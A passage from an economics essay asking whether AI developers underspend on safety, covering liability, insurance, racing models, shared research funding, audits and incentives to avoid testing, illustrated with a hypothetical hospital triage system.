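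The AI Futures Project's example, in which at least 70% of compute goes to outside customers, would require a much bigger change. Customers got about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and probably no more than about 27% of Anthropic's in early 2026. To reach 70%, Anthropic would have to shift more than two fifths of its total compute to customers from other work, mostly research, before adding any for safety.

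### Against national output

Jones's suggestion of at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year, is far more than any company's budget. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $22.4 billion a year on compute. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $72 billion. If both companies stopped serving customers, gave up capability research and spent all of this on safety, they would still be spending less than a quarter of what Jones suggests.

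Spending on AI safety is certainly far below Jones's 1%, even by the broadest definition. It is much less certain that spending should be that high, because the corrected version of Jones's model supports spending 1% only if the risk is well above 1%.

Shulman and Thornley's programme is a more realistic comparison for governments. It allows at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade, or $1 billion a year. Congress allowed the American institute $10 million for 2024, a hundredth of that annual figure, although other agencies also fund relevant research. OpenAI's monitoring may cost several times the programme's $1 billion a year, but it protects against misuse and failures of OpenAI's own models. It does not fund public research or checks on the models of companies that do no monitoring.

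## Why developers may spend too little

Economists have several reasons to expect developers to spend too little on safety, though falling short of Jones's 1% does not prove that they do. The most obvious reason is that a developer would pay for only part of the harm it might cause.

### Harm to other people

So far the developer of the hospital triage system has counted each death as a $10 million loss. Suppose instead that the developer pays only $1 million in damages per death and still keeps the whole $300 million benefit. If the system has the hidden defect, it kills 100 people, and the developer pays $100 million and still makes a $200 million profit. Perfect information about the defect is worth $70 million to society, but it is worth nothing to the developer, who would release the system even knowing it was defective.

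That doesn't change until damages pass $3 million per death, the point at which a defective system starts to lose money. At $5 million per death, perfect information is worth $20 million to the developer, and at $10 million it is worth the full $70 million. Lower damages still give the developer some reason to repair the system, but at $1 million per death the repair saves the developer only a tenth of what it is worth to society.

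Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, describes the dangers of advanced AI as externalities. A hospital buying an AI system can bargain with the developer over price and safety, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have dealt with the company whose model made it possible.

Weil proposes letting victims sue. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that American law falls short, partly because victims have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove when nobody has settled what reasonable care is. Under strict liability, the developer would pay however careful it had been. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could sharply raise what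 potential victims pay to insure against injury, leaving the people it should protect worse off. If it gave a patient $5 worth of extra safety but added $8 to their insurance bill, they would be $3 worse off.

Full liability can also make a developer too cautious, because a developer rarely earns the full value of its system's benefits. If the triage developer earned only $80 million of the $300 million benefit and paid $10 million per death, its expected damages of $100 million would exceed its income. It would then withhold a system with an expected net benefit to society of $200 million.

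A company can try to bind itself instead. At Anthropic, a trust whose members should have no financial interest in the company will generally elect a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so this protection depends heavily on what they want.

Governments could also tax the risk in advance. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks such a tax would be difficult to implement because nobody can clearly see how much a developer's particular action adds to the risk. A tax on compute, such as the AI chip tax Jones suggested, would be easier to collect. But careful and careless companies would pay the same amount per chip, and safety research would become more expensive too. The tax could fund public research, but it wouldn't make a safety test more valuable to the company that runs it.

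### Accidents larger than the company

Raising damages gives a company no further reason to spend on safety once they exceed what the company owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because no court can collect the rest. For the same reason, a power company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

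If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. A company with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, can lose at most *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* and takes too little care.

Suppose the triage developer owes the full $10 million per death but has only $100 million besides the $300 million it earns from the system. If the defect exists, the victims are owed $1 billion but can collect only $400 million. The company ends up $100 million worse off than if it had withheld the system, so perfect information is worth $10 million to it instead of $70 million. If it pays the $300 million to its shareholders before the lawsuits arrive, they gain $200 million even when the system is defective.

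Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that this is the main problem for the largest AI companies. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, assumes that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company could each pay that much. Trout thought that many smaller developers could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's position has since improved, and Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion.

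Much larger accidents are possible. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than 1% of that. The hypothetical accident that kills a million people through hospital software would cost $10 trillion, about nine times the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at $1.1 trillion.

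Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It adds that insurers may lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

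A government could make insurance compulsory for accidents that insurers can cover. The developer would then pay for the expected harm through its premiums. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company with few assets gains little from buying it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven tenths of the premium on covering losses they would otherwise never have to bear.

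Compulsory insurance makes companies safer only if insurers can tell how careful each company is and charge safer ones lower premiums. Otherwise, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, and the rule makes things worse. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. This requirement is a serious obstacle for AI, because even METR has had trouble establishing what the best models can do.

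Trout is more hopeful, arguing that insurers could refuse to cover a developer that skipped certain precautions, and could pay for safety research themselves. Trout's preferred law would cover only catastrophic risks and would encourage the few largest developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law.

There are other proposals for harms that no company could pay for:

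- Oxford Law Blogs describes a plan to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would give each a reason to watch the others.
- Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government cover such harms and charge every developer a fee based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers.
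- LawAI suggests punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

To illustrate the last idea, suppose a fault in the triage software has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, for an expected loss of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a much smaller accident. If the court would add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability rises by the missing $10 million before any catastrophe happens. LawAI acknowledges that this fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. The court would also have to estimate the 1-in-a-million chance, and experts cannot agree on numbers of that kind.

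### Racing against rivals

A developer that intends to be careful might still cut safety spending to keep up with its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

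The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, the argument runs as follows:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/*μ*.
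2. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, because a rival's system would also work with probability *s*.
3. The lower safety adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*.
4. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*.

This gives *s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, along with the results when every team knows every team's skill.

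| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if skills are unknown | Disaster if skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In these examples, the danger rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises when teams know each other's skill, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has reason to cut safety. The danger falls when skill matters more (a higher *μ*), because cutting safety then helps a team less.

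Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Here too, more companies make the race faster and more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects the technology to harm it more than help it. A company that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe.

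This may explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building it. In UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model also complicates the case for a compute tax. When there are few competitors, giving each company more resources can make the outcome safer, because each can put more into safety as well as speed.

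In one version of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies race, and the takeoff period again lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the companies instead followed a shared limit on capability research, set at the level best for the three together, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Requiring each company to use 25% of its compute for safety, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

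In Gan's model, each company races partly because it bears only some of the danger it creates and partly because it wants to win customers from its rivals. The contest for customers accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common limit at the 75% risk, and 44% at a 25% risk. Both percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their compute into capability research. Gan chose the strength of the contest to match that assumption rather than measuring it.

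*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some direct evidence that competition changes behaviour. People played a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Executives have far more at stake than these players, which could make them more or less willing to choose the unsafe option.

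The pressure to race has limits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that share the risk of a disaster. By Gan's account, it finds that the companies can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down without an agreement. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the United States is not in a real race with China. If so, one common argument against slowing down is weaker, but American companies would still be competing with each other.

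One company slowing down alone helps much less than a rule that applies to every company. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals only partly match it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can lead others to slow down if it makes a convincing commitment. They think having fewer companies or a cautious public project could also help. Lawsuits are a poor remedy. LawAI doubts that a court could hold one company responsible for harm that a rival caused by rushing to keep up.

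The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. The audits may make each company more careful at a given speed, but in Gan's model they don't reduce what the company gains from going faster.

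Sharing information has mixed effects on a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, while Armstrong and colleagues find that public ones make teams less careful. Both can be true because companies need to see what their rivals are doing to keep an agreement to slow down, but without an agreement, the same knowledge can encourage them to race. Gan considers a more extreme policy, under which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings. No company could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the same pace as under the common limit. In reality, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

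### Research that rivals can use

Unlike with capability research, a developer may gain more by waiting for a rival to do safety research. Suppose six developers could each avoid $30 million of expected losses if someone completed a $100 million safety project. The project is worth $180 million to the six together, but any one of them would lose $70 million by paying for it alone. If each stood to gain $120 million, the project would be worth paying for alone, but each developer would still prefer that another paid.

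Trout expects this to hold back exploratory work in particular. A company has to pay for it before knowing whether it will succeed, and competitors can easily copy the ideas. Even if a company keeps its research secret, its rivals may learn something from seeing its product work.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may be similarly tempted to delay entering a market so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments. Competition can therefore cause delay as well as haste, depending on whether a company gains more from being first or from watching others make mistakes.

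Some safety research pays for itself. Companies have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because it improves their products. Research on dangers that no customer has yet encountered is less likely to pay for itself.

Shared funding fits this problem best. American car insurers jointly pay for an institute that develops safer designs and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout thinks an insurer owned by AI developers could fund similar work, because it would benefit from research that made all its owners safer. Governments can also pay, as Britain and the United States already do on a small scale.

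Subsidies for individual companies are less promising. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses mathematical models of AI races and finds that helping the more safety-conscious companies does not reliably make the race safer unless they care much more about safety than their rivals do.

### Buyers who cannot tell

A hospital choosing between two triage systems may be unable to tell which is safer. Suppose one developer buys the repair programme for $20 million and covers it by raising its price by $2 for each of the 10 million uses. The repair is worth $5 per use to patients, so the hospital should pay the extra $2 if it can see the difference in safety. If it can't, it will probably buy the cheaper system, and the careful developer will lose the sale.

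The economic studies that Trout reviews generally find that companies take less care when buyers know less about safety. Ordinary users of a chatbot can learn a lot from public tests and reviews. Businesses that build AI into their operations find it harder to judge how safe a system is, because it is complex, changes quickly and may fail in ways that depend on how they use it.

A developer could show that it is confident in its system by offering a warranty. If it promised hospitals $10 million for every death the hidden defect causes, the warranty would cost an average of $5 per use for a repaired system and $10 for an unrepaired one. Careless developers would therefore pay more to offer it. But a warranty is worth little from a company that could not pay, and it doesn't help people who never dealt with the hospital.

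Independent audits can also show buyers how safe a system is. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit helps a buyer only if it is thorough and the buyer learns what it found. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard both can be to achieve.

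Investors face a similar problem, although the law entitles them to a prospectus. In the Fortune commentary *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

### Reasons not to look

Safety staff also have trouble showing their own managers what they achieved. If the developer pays for a repair that cuts the chance of the hidden defect from 10% to 5%, the chance that nothing goes wrong rises only from 90% to 95%. After a year without incident, the board can see what the repair cost but has almost no evidence that it did anything. A manager who cut the programme would probably also have had a year without incident, and would have spent less.

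Finding a problem can be worse for a manager than finding nothing. The developer described earlier pays $1 million per death and earns $200 million even from a defective system. If the law required it to withhold a system with a known defect, a perfect test would have a 10% chance of costing it that $200 million. The test would then have an expected cost to the developer of $20 million even if the testers worked for free, so it might prefer not to know whether the system is defective.

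Liability can also discourage developers from looking for defects. If courts award $1 million per death when a developer did not know about a defect and $10 million when it did, an internal report that reveals the defect can make release unprofitable. This problem is smaller if courts treat a failure to test as negligence. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can give companies a strong incentive to take care, because a company that meets the required standard is not liable. The standard would have to require companies to look for problems as well as fix known ones.

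There is little direct evidence that AI companies avoid tests for these reasons. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes, that evaluations may lead it to delay, restrict or cancel a release, which could harm its competitive position and customer relations. Trout cites press reports that leading companies have rushed tests for dangerous abilities or run them only after release. Those companies may have been avoiding bad news, but they may equally have been in a hurry.

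Compulsory testing addresses this problem better than higher damages because the company can't choose not to look. The company should not control what the testers examine, since it could otherwise meet the rule by testing where it expects to find nothing. Illinois's audits may help, depending on how much freedom the auditors have.

### When spending may be high enough

These problems don't apply equally to every kind of harm. A business that uses AI to write contracts or answer customers will stop paying if the system keeps making mistakes. According to Trout, unreliability already slows the use of AI in sensitive work such as finance, so a company that solved it would gain a large advantage. When products are close substitutes, companies may even spend too much on safety, because each dollar wins customers from a rival without making the market as a whole much better off.

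Reputation adds to this pressure. A company with a bad record may lose staff and investors as well as customers. There is also some reason to doubt that more liability would help, since Trout notes that research on ordinary products sometimes finds it has little or no effect on safety. But people often judge the whole industry together, so one company's disaster could damage every company, and a careless company can benefit from the others' good reputation.

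The market rewards protection against frequent failures much more than protection against rare catastrophes, because a customer may use a system for years without learning whether it is safe from catastrophes. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones used, about 70% wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. When the examples of safety research also included work on biased AI, that percentage hardly changed, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, though the evidence is modest because the survey measured opinions, not spending.

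Rules that force companies to spend more can also waste money. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation point out that insurers have sometimes encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information, and have underpriced policies to win business. An audit can waste money too if the auditor only checks that documents exist.

British nuclear regulation deliberately requires more spending on safety than the measured benefit would justify, through its test of gross disproportion. In medicine, spending that much can do more harm than good by taking money from other patients' care, as it would if a health service with a fixed budget paid $20 million for the triage repair.

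Compulsory spending may also protect established companies. A $5 million audit is trivial for a developer with $10 billion of revenue and ruinous for one with $10 million. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude companies that could easily pay for the expected harm. The Illinois law reduces this problem by covering only large developers. The racing models suggest that fewer competitors might be safer, but customers could then pay higher prices, and a few companies would have more power over the technology.

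Finally, some safety spending makes AI more capable. If a $100 million project makes a model both safer and more useful, the developer may already have enough reason to pay for it, and a subsidy would mostly replace the developer's own money. The subsidy could also speed up development of the next, more dangerous model. Public money would probably do more good funding work that customers don't reward, such as studying how a model might escape human control.
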